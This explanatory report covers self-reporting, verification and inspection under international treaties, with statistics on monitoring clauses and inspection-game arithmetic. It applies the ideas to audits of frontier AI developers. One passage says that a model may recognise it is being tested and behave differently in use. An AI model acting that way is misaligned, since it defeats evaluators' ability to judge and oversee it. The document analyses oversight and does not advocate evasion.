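# Checking self-reported compliance with international agreements, and with AI safety commitments, by external audit

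## What self-reporting, verification and audit mean

Self-reporting means that a party to an agreement supplies the information on whether it has met its own obligations. For example, a government counts its missiles, estimates its emissions or lists its chemical plants, and sends the results to the other parties. Verification means that someone else gathers and weighs evidence on whether that party complies. In an external audit, an outside body examines an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard.

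Much of this vocabulary comes from arms control. People now also use it in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made safety promises that outsiders cannot easily check.

### From obligation to response

A compliance system has five steps: an obligation, a self-report, a check of that report, a judgement on compliance, and a response. An agreement can leave out the last three and still produce a steady flow of reports.

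The wording of an obligation strongly affects how hard it is to verify compliance. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit. A single missile is enough to violate a ban, but to check a limit, inspectors have to know the total number. This encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to ban the whole class of missiles instead of leaving each side a few. Vague duties are even harder to verify, because the parties can disagree about what would breach a promise to take "appropriate measures".

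Treaties usually call the self-report a declaration. A baseline declaration lists what a party holds when the treaty takes effect, and periodic declarations record what has changed. Some treaties also require notice of particular events, such as military exercises. A typical arms control declaration gives the number, location, type and status of the weapons it covers. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has its own inspectors, while parties to the Landmine Convention send theirs to the UN Secretary-General.

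UNIDIR uses "monitoring" for the collection of information, such as by a camera in a factory or a team counting missiles, and "verification" for the whole process that ends in a judgement. A panel of government experts convened by the United Nations (2007) defined verification in nearly the same way. It added that an international body may do the checking, but the states party to the treaty have the final responsibility for assessing compliance. Governments can therefore disagree about whether a broken seal reported by an inspector matters.

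The response to a breach depends partly on why it happened. The United Nations panel distinguishes deliberate breaches from inadvertent ones, where a state has misread its duties or does not fully know them. Advice and practical help suit inadvertent breaches. A deliberate breach that threatens other states may warrant anything from a request for clarification to action by the Security Council.

Some agreements deliberately separate review from enforcement. The World Trade Organization reviews its members' trade policies, but its rules bar the use of these reviews as a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes, according to *MRV* (measurement, reporting and verification), the Pew Center's 2010 survey of five international regimes. By contrast, under the Montreal Protocol, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, a country can lose its eligibility for support or exemptions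 because of a poor review, which is also used in a separate non-compliance procedure.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a treaty bans a toxic substance and requires each party to declare its remaining stock. A state declares 200 containers, all in one depot. Inspectors count 200 containers there, open every one, and find what the state listed. The declaration is correct, because everything in it is true. But it is incomplete, because it leaves out another 50 containers, stored in a different province, that the state was also required to declare.

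Counting and sampling at the depot could not have revealed this. Even if the inspectors returned there every month with better instruments, they would learn nothing more about the warehouse.

A little arithmetic makes the gap plainer. Say that the state has also emptied 10 of the 200 declared containers and refilled them with water, and that the inspectors have time to open only 20, which they pick at random. The chance that they open at least one of the 10 is

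$$1 - \binom{190}{20}\Big/\binom{200}{20} \approx 0.66$$

or about two in three. This is a detection probability: the chance that a verification scheme finds a violation of a given size if there is one. Opening 40 containers raises it to about 90 per cent, and opening all 200 makes it certain. For the 50 containers in the warehouse, the detection probability of the same inspection is zero, however many lids the inspectors lift.

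To find undeclared stock, inspectors need evidence beyond the country's declaration. Old production records might show that the country once made enough of the substance to fill 250 containers. Import figures, satellite pictures or a visit to an unlisted site might also help. This is harder than counting declared stock, because nobody has told the inspectors where to look or how much there is to find.

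The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use civil nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, builds the distinction into its objectives. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists three for states under its comprehensive agreements: detecting the diversion of declared material from declared sites, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. In the invented case, these would correspond to the water in the 10 containers, a secret production line inside the depot, and the warehouse. An article in the *IAEA Bulletin* concedes that work on completeness cannot be effective without a high level of cooperation from the state, but a state with a hidden warehouse has the least reason to cooperate.

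The state also has a reason to welcome inspectors at the depot. UNIDIR warns that a violator may occasionally use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". The inspectors' report on the 200 containers would be accurate, and the state could cite it to anyone who asked about the rest.

"Completeness" also has a weaker sense, which can mislead. The Pew Center notes that the Montreal Protocol's secretariat reports on the completeness of the parties' data but not on their quality. Complete here means roughly that countries have sent in the figures they owed, so a state's data can be complete even if the figures are wrong.

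### Who can check

A treaty secretariat, the permanent office that administers an agreement, is often the first to read a self-report. Some secretariats do little more than collect and circulate the reports they receive. UNIDIR describes the agency for the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone as tiny and essentially a clearing-house for information.

An international inspectorate has technical staff with a legal right to visit sites. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are the main examples. Inspectorates share their results with states that lack their own satellites or laboratories. They also tend to check all parties equally, whether or not they are likely violators, which is expensive but makes the scheme easier for everyone to accept.

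Other states also check compliance, and those that can afford it use national technical means, their own instruments for watching others, such as satellites and seismometers. UNIDIR says the term is, in practice, also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services know. Governments sometimes pass such information to an inspectorate, but this risks making the inspectorate dependent on one country and revealing what that country's satellites can see. Peer review is a gentler form of checking, in which government representatives question a country about its report, usually after experts have gone through it.

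Private auditors are better known for checking company accounts than for checking compliance with treaties. A firm with the right expertise examines an organisation's non-public records under a contract and reports its conclusions to people who cannot see those records.

The public can also check compliance, mostly through campaign groups, researchers and journalists. Landmine Monitor, a consortium of non-governmental organisations, gathers and publishes facts every year on states' compliance with the Landmine Convention, and it also covers states that never joined. Such groups can publish immediately and without diplomatic caution, but their information can be wrong or incomplete because they rely almost entirely on open sources.

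People harmed by a violation often notice it before any official does. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, borrows an idea from research on the US Congress, which relies for much of its oversight of government agencies on "fire alarms", meaning citizens and interest groups that complain when an agency harms them. An exporter shut out of a foreign market will complain to its own government, which can take up the case. A political prisoner can't rely on their government in this way, because it is the one that broke the agreement. Dai argues that how states arrange monitoring depends on whether victims can monitor compliance with little effort and whether their governments share their interests.

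### Ways of checking

The cheapest method is a desk review. Experts read the report in an office, compare it with earlier reports and other sources, and check whether it is consistent and follows the reporting rules. In the case of the 200 containers, they would catch a sum that did not add up or a figure that had jumped since last year without explanation, but they would not detect the water.

An on-site inspection sends inspectors to a site for a limited time, under a mandate that defines what they may measure, photograph and take away. Routine inspections cover declared sites under a regular schedule or quota, so the host can prepare. Short-notice and random visits give the host less time to prepare, without implying any accusation.

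A party to a treaty can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another party of a violation, and inspectors can visit places that the suspected party never declared. Treaties differ in how hard it is to start one. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, while under a "green light" rule, it waits for a vote in favour. A suspected state with many allies would much prefer the green-light rule. The United Nations panel cautions that a challenge inspection is of little use unless some state is willing to request it and the inspectors arrive before the evidence is gone.

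Hosts have legitimate military and commercial secrets, which a procedure called managed access is meant to protect. The host may cover equipment or switch off computers that have no bearing on the treaty. The inspectors may choose at random which parts of a site to enter.

Remote measurement is done from a distance, by satellite, aircraft, seismometer or air and water sampling. It can reveal things nobody declared, if they leave a trace the instrument can detect. A satellite might show lorries at the warehouse, but it would not show what was in the containers.

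Auditors examine objects and also how an organisation works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. At an AI company, the auditor might study how the company trained a model and how it divides its computing power, read its governance records on a decision to release, and interview staff. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

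A model evaluation is a much narrower test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user write malicious software. An audit may use evaluations, but they cannot settle every safety claim alone, because risk also arises from a company's security, its hardware and how it makes decisions. (Usage of these terms varies. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of systems or organisations, and "verification" only for confirming a specific claim.) Unlike the chemical depot, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

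### States and companies

Treaties bind states, which have to answer for more than their own ministries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons cover all peaceful nuclear activities in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, according to the IAEA. The country's declaration therefore covers the nuclear activities of private firms. The firms admit inspectors, but the government is responsible for complying and submits the report.

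A state may sign in good faith and still be wrong, because the 50 containers could belong to a company that no official has ever visited. The United Nations panel observed that some states have serious trouble monitoring what individuals and private bodies do in their territory.

Under most AI safety commitments, a company makes a promise to a government or to the public, sometimes alongside its rivals, and then reports on its own compliance. This arrangement lacks the reciprocity that helps sustain treaty verification. States accept inspectors largely because they want other states inspected too, and each gets about as much access as it gives. A developer that lets an auditor in gains no matching right to inspect a competitor.

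The terms of access also differ. A treaty normally sets out inspectors' rights in advance for all parties. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers that admit outside assessors usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The members of an international inspectorate share its costs, normally by a United Nations formula based roughly on the size of each economy, so no state pays its inspectors alone. A company that commissions an audit, by contrast, may well pay the whole bill. Auditor independence is the degree to which an auditor's selection, pay, access and right to publish are outside the audited organisation's control. An auditor can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors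 to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

The problem of completeness applies equally to AI developers. A developer can publish accurate test results for the model it sells and leave out a more capable one that only its own staff use. Tests of the public model, however good, give no information about the internal one, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company. Correctness is also harder to establish, because a developer can alter a model, or the software around it, after an audit, whereas the contents of a sealed container stay the same. An audit finding that was accurate when the auditor wrote it may mislead within days or weeks.

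When a government or company says it has kept its word, a reader deciding how much to believe needs to know who wrote the report, who checked it, and who paid for the check. The reader also needs to know whether the checker saw only the paperwork, the declared sites, or undeclared sites, and what would have happened if the government or company had failed the check.

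## How many agreements rely on the parties' own reports

About seven in ten international agreements that call for data on compliance rely on the parties to supply it. More than half of these self-reporting agreements name nobody to check the data. These figures come from the Continent of International Law (COIL), a project of the political scientist Barbara Koremenos that covers 235 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. It is the best available count because Koremenos drew the agreements at random. Earlier research on international cooperation mostly used case studies, which scholars typically chose to illustrate their own theories.

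The figures on self-reporting come from *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010), a draft without a conclusion. Most of its tables give only rounded percentages, but the groups are so small that each percentage fits only one whole number of agreements, so readers can calculate the counts.

### How Koremenos drew the sample

The United Nations Charter requires member states to register every treaty they make, and the UN publishes them in its Treaty Series. By 2009 the online series held more than 50,000 agreements. For *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) listed all the agreements under eight subject headings, such as "Investment", "Environment" and "Disarmament", put them in random order, and examined each one to decide whether it belonged in the sample.

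She left out agreements too vague for anyone to judge, even in principle, whether a party had kept them. She also left out agreements that only arranged future negotiations or carried out the terms of an earlier treaty. Most of the exclusions, however, were agreements between one state and an international organisation. IAEA inspectors get their access largely through agreements of this kind, so the sample omits many of the documents that set out international inspections in most detail.

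After nine months of training, at least two coders separately read each agreement and answered more than 500 questions about it. On average they disagreed on about 15 questions, or 4 per cent of those with fixed answers, and settled these differences with Koremenos. The coders worked only from the text. Koremenos argues that trying to deduce what the negotiators "really meant" would be endless and, for most agreements in a random sample, impossible.

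Few of the agreements are famous. They include a 1969 exchange of letters between Norway and Sweden on the free passage of salmon in Lake Vänern, a 1961 agreement between Argentina and Chile to protect their border forests from fire, and many agreements for the sale of American farm products. In the totals, the salmon letters count as much as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is also in the sample.

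### From 235 agreements to 22

The number of agreements falls at each step from having any monitoring at all to naming someone who verifies the parties' reports.

| | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 103 | 43 | 42 | 47 | 235 |
| Create a system of monitoring | 60 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 134 |
| Call for compliance data | 22 | 17 | 19 | 18 | 76 |
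| Get the data from self-reports | 20 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 53 |
| Name someone to verify the self-reports | 5 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 22 |

Koremenos and Raustiala print the top two rows and the totals of 76 and 53. The other numbers are reconstructions from their percentages. (One small discrepancy remains: the percentages for data collection imply 78 agreements, but the later tables cover 76, and the missing two are security agreements.)

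Some of the other 213 agreements have different ways of checking compliance. Nearly half of the drop from 134 to 76 comes from investment treaties. Of the 29 investment agreements with monitoring, only about three call for compliance data, because the rest depend on investors to complain. A company that believes a foreign government has seized its factory can bring a claim against that government without needing an annual report to learn of the seizure.

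Among the 76 agreements that call for data, self-reports supply it in 91 per cent of those on economics, 76 per cent on the environment, 67 per cent on security and 42 per cent on human rights. About 18 of the 22 economic agreements in this group concern agricultural commodities, and the sample contains at least a dozen sales of American farm products to countries such as Paraguay, Bangladesh and Egypt, so the 91 per cent figure is weak evidence about trade or finance agreements in general. Human rights agreements rely least on self-reports because they more often assign data gathering to an existing intergovernmental organisation (about seven of 19) or to a body that the treaty creates (about three).

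Of the 53 agreements that rely on self-reports, 31 do not specify who verifies them. This omission is most common in economics and human rights, at three-quarters of the agreements in each. Five agreements assign verification to an existing intergovernmental organisation and four to a treaty body, so nine of the 53 (17 per cent) have an international verifier. The remaining 13 fall under "other". Koremenos and Raustiala do not break this group down, but it probably includes agreements in which the parties verify one another's reports, since the table has no separate column for them.

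An agreement can also provide for checks without naming a verifier. Of the 18 security agreements that call for data, 15 get information from on-site inspection and 12 rely on self-reports, so at least nine must use both. Only eight of the 12 name someone to verify the reports, so at least one agreement provides for inspections without specifying who verifies its self-reports. The count of 22 therefore includes only explicit clauses, and the number of agreements with some outside check is higher.

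On-site inspection is much more common in some fields than in others. It supplies information in 15 security agreements, seven of the 17 environmental agreements that call for data, three of the 19 on human rights, and none of the 22 on economics. Koremenos and Raustiala suggest that inspections are expensive for environmental agreements and that states see human rights inspections as too great an intrusion on their sovereignty.

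These groups are small, so the percentages are rough. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 38 per cent for human rights (three of 19 agreements) and from about 61 to 94 per cent for security (15 of 18). These ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the two fields holds despite the uncertainty.

A 1998 study that Raustiala edited with two colleagues found that four of the 19 wildlife agreements concluded since 1970 (21 per cent) provided for on-site inspection. The share is similar in COIL, at seven of the 43 environmental agreements (16 per cent).

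Koremenos later published a book on the project, and some of its figures seem to conflict with the draft. Its chapter *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 60 per cent of agreements call for monitoring, close to the draft's 57 per cent. But it also reports that 63 per cent of human rights agreements delegate monitoring to an existing intergovernmental organisation, compared with 36 per cent in the draft. The two figures probably use different denominators, since fifteen agreements are 36 per cent of the 42 on human rights but 63 per cent of the 24 that have any monitoring.

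In the opening chapter of *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos reports that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements involve intergovernmental organisations, compared with 56 per cent in the draft. The same change would explain this difference. The book also reports that 89 per cent of disarmament agreements call for monitoring, which in the draft was eight agreements out of nine.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

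An agreement can provide for monitoring on a regular schedule or only after someone complains. Koremenos and Raustiala call the first "police patrols" and the second "fire alarms". Dai also used these terms, which come from research on the US Congress.

In a police patrol, a treaty body, a third party or the member states themselves regularly examine the parties' conduct and decide whether they are complying. Under the International Coffee Agreement, for example, importing countries required a certificate of origin with every shipment, and the International Coffee Organization received the information. IAEA inspections of nuclear plants are also police patrols.

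With a fire alarm, the monitoring body waits for a member state or an outsider to report a violation. The coders classified the right to request an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, as a fire alarm. A challenge inspection therefore belongs in this category because it starts with an accusation, even though inspectors visit a site.

Of the 60 economic agreements with monitoring, 63 per cent use only complaints procedures ("fire alarms"), and among investment agreements the share is 93 per cent. Environmental and security agreements more often use only regular monitoring (57 and 48 per cent). More than half of the human rights agreements with monitoring combine regular monitoring with a complaints procedure, a far higher share than in any other field.

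The "regular" category is broader than the name "police patrol" suggests, because it includes self-reporting. A government that sends a form to a secretariat once a year and one that admits inspectors once a year both count as having regular monitoring. A high share of regular monitoring in a field is therefore not evidence that outsiders examine anything there.

The best monitoring system for an agreement depends largely on who can see a violation. Everyone can detect a nuclear test above ground, so states can watch for one themselves and may not need formal monitoring. A "fire alarm" system, which relies on complaints, suits violations that the victims notice first, such as an unfair trade barrier. Hardly anyone would come across a secret chemical weapons plant in their normal work, so finding one probably takes a "patrol" system, in which inspectors actively look for violations.

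Fire alarms also use few government resources, because private groups do the searching for violations. Under the environmental agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, individuals and campaign groups could bring allegations to an international body, which could investigate and publish a report.

If this reasoning is right, states should write monitoring into an agreement when they cannot easily tell whether the others are keeping it. Koremenos and Raustiala tested this on 232 of the agreements. A separate group of coders had used research into each agreement's background to judge what obstacles to cooperation it faced. One obstacle was uncertainty about behaviour, meaning a state cannot easily see whether its partners are complying. Under a convention on compensation for injured workers, for example, any government can look up whether another country's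 law treats foreign workers equally, but it is much harder to find out whether officials there enforce that law.

In the statistical model, uncertainty about behaviour raised the predicted probability of a monitoring clause from 44 to 92 per cent for an otherwise average agreement. The probability rose from 47 to 85 per cent when the agreement also faced other problems, such as a strong temptation to cheat.

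States were more cautious about letting anyone else do the monitoring. Among agreements that faced other problems, the probability of giving a monitoring role to someone other than the member states was 33 per cent without uncertainty about behaviour and 71 per cent with it. Among agreements without those other problems, the figures were 15 and 20 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. States seem to accept an outside monitor mainly when they cannot see what their partners are doing and also have reason to distrust them.

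These estimates are tentative, and Koremenos and Raustiala mark this part of the draft "very preliminary". Their model correctly predicts whether an agreement has monitoring in at most 67 per cent of cases, while guessing "yes" every time would be right in 57 per cent. Koremenos found uncertainty about behaviour in only 15 per cent of the 145 agreements in an earlier version of the sample, so the jump from 44 to 92 per cent is probably based on a few dozen agreements. Coders also had to judge whether an agreement faced this problem, whereas they could check the text for a clause.

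In the model, agreements on human rights and the environment were less likely to include monitoring than economic agreements with similar problems. This suggests that need only partly explains which agreements include monitoring.

### Late, missing and incomplete reports

In 1990 and 1991 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how well countries were meeting their duty to report under major environmental agreements. GAO's *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992) gives figures for the seven that were then in force.

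| Agreement | Subject | Parties that had to report | Parties that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Whaling Convention | Whale catches | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Nitrogen Oxides Protocol | Air pollution | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting substances | 65 | 52 | 80% |
| International Tropical Timber Agreement | Timber trade | 47 | 22 | 47% |
| London Dumping Convention | Dumping of waste at sea | 64 | 19 | 30% |
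| CITES | Trade in endangered species | 104 | 25 | 24% |
| MARPOL | Pollution from ships | 57 | 13 | 23% |

In total, countries owed 360 reports and submitted 153, or about 43 per cent. The figures for CITES and the timber agreement count only reports that arrived on time, so some of the missing ones may have come in later. From 1981 to 1987, late CITES reports were on average more than eight months overdue. Such delays made it harder for the secretariat to identify illegal trade and the species it endangered.

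Many of the reports that did arrive had gaps. Of the 52 countries that responded under the Montreal Protocol, only 29 sent complete data. Another 16 sent incomplete data, and seven said they had no data.

The number of reports can also be a poor guide to how much of the problem they cover. Those 29 countries accounted for 85 per cent of the world's consumption of the substances in question, so the missing data mattered less than the count suggests. Under MARPOL the missing data mattered more than the count suggests, because the countries that reported had only about 27 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, and two countries that together had roughly 20 per cent did not report.

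Most of the reasons secretariat officials gave GAO for gaps in reporting were practical. Many developing countries lacked the staff and money to collect the data, and 31 of the 33 that belonged to the London Dumping Convention did not report. One country had only one government officer and two consultants to inspect ships. Under the Montreal Protocol, customs records often did not distinguish between substances, and importers treated their figures as confidential.

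Rich countries missed deadlines too, often because they gave reporting a low priority or had to gather records from many offices. The United States was one of 14 industrialised countries whose reports to the London Dumping Convention were missing in April 1990, and it sent its report almost a year later.

A missing report doesn't prove a violation. The US State Department objected that the review seemed to treat poor reporting as a sign of poor compliance. GAO replied that it meant only that it is difficult to judge how well countries are complying without complete reports. Its explanation for the gaps is consistent with that reply but also gives some cause for concern, because a country that lacks the officials to report on its ship inspections may also lack the officials to carry them out.

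Even complete reports would mostly have gone unchecked. Each secretariat had four to 20 staff and an annual budget of no more than about $3 million. By comparison, the International Labour Organization, which oversees labour conventions and reviews countries' reports on them, had around 1,740 staff and a budget of more than $165 million. Of the environmental secretariats, only the one for CITES had the authority to verify reports or assess compliance independently. It paid a private organisation in Cambridge, the Wildlife Trade Monitoring Unit, to analyse the data, and it published reports on violations. In very serious cases it could recommend that the other parties stop trading with a country.

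These figures show how badly a reporting duty can fail, but they are more than three decades old, so they can't be used to estimate how many reports are overdue under the same agreements today.

Human rights treaties also depend heavily on reports from governments. Their texts often provide for several monitors, but most of the bodies that administer them have rarely done more than collect what governments send. Some scholars concluded that such reports make no difference. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, point to newer research that links reporting to better human rights practices. To write an honest report, a government has to find out what its own police and prisons are doing, which may be useful even if nobody verifies the report. But the link could also arise because governments that are already improving are more willing to report. Checking whether the reports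 are accurate would still require independent measurements.

### What treaty texts leave out

COIL counts what negotiators wrote down, but monitoring often develops afterwards. *Post-2012 Climate Policy* (2010), from the climate institute C2ES (formerly the Pew Center), describes five international review systems, all of which evolved through later decisions and practice. Except in relatively new regimes, the treaty text rarely contained the complete system. It usually established the idea of a review, and governments worked out its scope and operation later, so a coder who read only the treaty would miss most of the checking.

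The texts of agreements leave out some of the monitoring that takes place. The commission that oversees the agreement on Baltic Sea pollution, for example, reviewed how countries carried out commitments made under a different organisation, the International Maritime Organization. Koremenos and Raustiala also point out that states rarely need permission to use their own satellites and seismometers, so most agreements do not mention them.

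States may have deliberately left out who verifies the parties' reports in some of the 31 agreements that do not specify this. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes omit important provisions from a treaty by design. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provisions for punishment, while the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s and later set them out in great detail. This probably does not mean that states care less about nuclear weapons than about coffee quotas. Her argument concerns punishment, however, so it does not establish that the omissions about verification were deliberate.

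All of this suggests that the COIL figures understate how much checking takes place. But parties may also ignore a clause or never use it. Most parties to MARPOL did not report, although they had a clear duty to, and a coder would still have recorded that the agreement collects compliance data. Similarly, an agreement may include a right to inspect that no one has ever used. Finding out what the parties did takes evidence beyond the texts of the agreements.

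The choice of agreements limits the figures as well. Koremenos sampled each field separately and did not weight the fields by size, so the overall 57 per cent with monitoring describes her chosen mix, in which 44 per cent of the agreements are economic, and is not an estimate for all treaties. Comparisons within a field are safer, but the sample leaves out agreements too vague to check, which probably raises the share with monitoring. It also leaves out informal agreements, such as those among the Group of Seven, a group of large, rich democracies. Because the sample ends in 2006, it cannot show whether states have since become more willing to name someone to verify what they report.

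## When checking deters cheating: the theory

A missing verification clause matters only if checking would change what the parties do. Game theorists have studied whether inspections deter cheating since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). The basic models can be worked through by hand, but they depend on strong assumptions, some of which are false for particular treaties.

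### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses L if inspectors catch it. Both amounts are relative to honest compliance, which counts as zero. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth on average

$$(1-p)G - pL$$

The government does better by complying when this is negative, which means

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a cheater gains 1 when undetected (G) and loses 3 when caught (L), the threshold is a 1/4 chance of detection. Inspectors who would catch 30% of violations make the expected gain from cheating negative (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so a scheme that would miss most violations can still deter them. At a 20% detection rate, the expected gain is positive (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2).

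The more a party could gain from undetected cheating, the higher p must be to deter it. If undetected cheating brought 9 instead of 1, p would have to exceed 75 per cent. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more if nobody is supposed to have any. UNIDIR advises that bans are easier to verify than limits, but the parties to a ban may also need a better chance of finding a violation.

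L depends on what the other parties do after they detect a violation. In a paper sceptical of arms control, NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Suppose the other parties punish only half of the violations they detect, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain. With G at 1 and L at 3, the detection probability then has to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. If they punish a quarter or fewer, even perfect inspection is not enough. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that where members have to apply the sanctions themselves, the arrangement lasts only if they have an incentive to do so.

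Harsher punishment may be a poor substitute for more inspection. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on law enforcement, disputes the usual assumption that an authority can set the penalty and the detection probability separately. In its model, a heavier fine reduces offending at any given level of monitoring, but it also narrows the range of monitoring that the authority can sustain, so deterrence may fall overall. Something similar could happen with treaties if governments lose interest in inspections that rarely find anything.

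Deterrence also depends on how often inspections take place. Avenhaus considers a site where the cheat's gain grows until inspectors detect the violation. If the gain grows by 4 units a year and the cheat loses 1 unit when detected, the gain exceeds the loss after three months. Annual inspections would not deter the cheat even if they detected every violation, but equally reliable inspections every two months would.

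The deterrence condition assumes that a government weighs gains against losses as a single decision-maker and has a fair idea of p, the probability of detection. Deterrence depends on the government's estimate of p, which may differ from the true value. The obvious test is to make inspections more likely while keeping penalties the same, and see whether violations fall. A low number of violations is weak evidence of deterrence by itself, because a treaty that nobody wants to break would also have few violations.

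### How many items to inspect

In nuclear safeguards, much of the detection probability comes from random sampling. If a state has falsified d of its N declared items, and the inspectors accept a probability b of missing all of them, they need to inspect about

$$n \approx \left(1-b^{1/d}\right)\left(N-\frac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

items. A statistical manual for nuclear inspectors, published by the IAEA (1982), gives this formula in a slightly different arrangement.

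It comes from asking how all d falsified items could escape. The chance that any one of them escapes is 1 − n/N. If the escapes were independent, the chance that all d escape would be (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times, and setting this equal to b gives n = N(1 − b^(1/d)). But inspectors don't pick the same item twice, so the exact chance of missing everything is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{d-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{N-i}\right)$$

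The formula replaces each N − i in this product with their average, N − (d − 1)/2.

In the depot with 200 declared containers, 10 are full of water. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all 10, n is about (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) × 195.5, or 40.2, so they need to open 41 containers. If the state has falsified only one container, they need to open 0.9 × 200, or 180.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a violation they care about. The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb, and divides it by the amount in each item to get d. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 360 items, each containing 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. A state would have to empty about 22 of them to obtain 8 kilograms, and a sample of 48 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In another example, a store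 has 12,000 uranium items and the state would have to falsify 75, so a sample of 470 gives the same chance. That sample is 4 per cent of the uranium items, compared with 13 per cent of the plutonium items.

A state could also take a little from many items. The IAEA plans for this by combining quick checks with more precise ones (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*). If the state half-empties 20 containers instead of emptying 10, a sample of 21 is enough, provided the instruments can detect a half-empty container.

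Spreading the theft across different kinds of material doesn't help the state much either. In the manual's example, a plant has seven groups of items, and inspectors choose each group's sample to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kilograms of uranium if all of it came from that group. The manual then considers three ways of splitting the loss between groups. The chance of missing the part taken from a single group is sometimes above 80 per cent, but the chance of missing every part is between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent in all three cases.

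The approximation has little effect on the sample size. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation requires the same number of samples as the IAEA's formula or up to three fewer. A more serious weakness is the assumption that all items in a group contain the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who empties as few items as possible. If ten of the 360 plutonium items held 0.8 kilograms each, the operator could take the full 8 kilograms from those ten, and the inspectors would need to check more than 90 items instead of 48.

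Undeclared items defeat the formula, because N covers only the state's own list, which leaves out the 50 containers in the warehouse. A state that is deciding where to cheat will compare the risks, and if the risk at an undeclared warehouse is 5 per cent, raising the detection probability at the depot from 90 to 99 per cent won't deter it. Detection has to exceed the threshold on every route open to the state. (Good inspections at the depot still have some value, because a secret warehouse costs money and leaves traces that other methods might pick up.)

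*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* uses simulation to estimate detection probabilities for a sampling plan, based on typical IAEA inspection data and realistic measurement errors. Another way to test a plan would be to plant falsified items and count how often inspectors find them. Both methods test how well inspectors examine the items on a list, but neither tests whether the list is complete.

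### False alarms

In the models so far, inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse an honest party. This is reasonable when they open a container and find water, but less so when they must decide whether the difference between two uncertain measurements is suspicious.

Suppose 5 of 100 parties are cheating, and a check flags 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest parties. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 cheats and 4.75 of the 95 honest parties, so only 49 per cent of the flagged parties are cheats. If one party in 100 were cheating, the share would fall to 15 per cent.

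A pass from the same check is much more reliable than an alarm. About 91 parties would pass, including an average of only 0.5 cheats. Applying a second check with the same error rates to the flagged parties would raise the share of alarms that are real to 94 per cent, but only if the two checks' errors are independent. That is unlikely if both use the same faulty records.

The IAEA's advisers had recognised this problem by 1977, when they proposed provisional numerical goals for safeguards. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists a false-alarm probability among these goals, along with a detection probability, a detection time and a significant quantity of material.

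False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest party faces a false alarm with probability a, and each one costs it F, the detection probability has to exceed

$$\frac{G+aF}{G+L}$$

With G at 1, L at 3, F at 2 and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the threshold rises from 25 to 35 per cent. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, but they will then miss more cheats.

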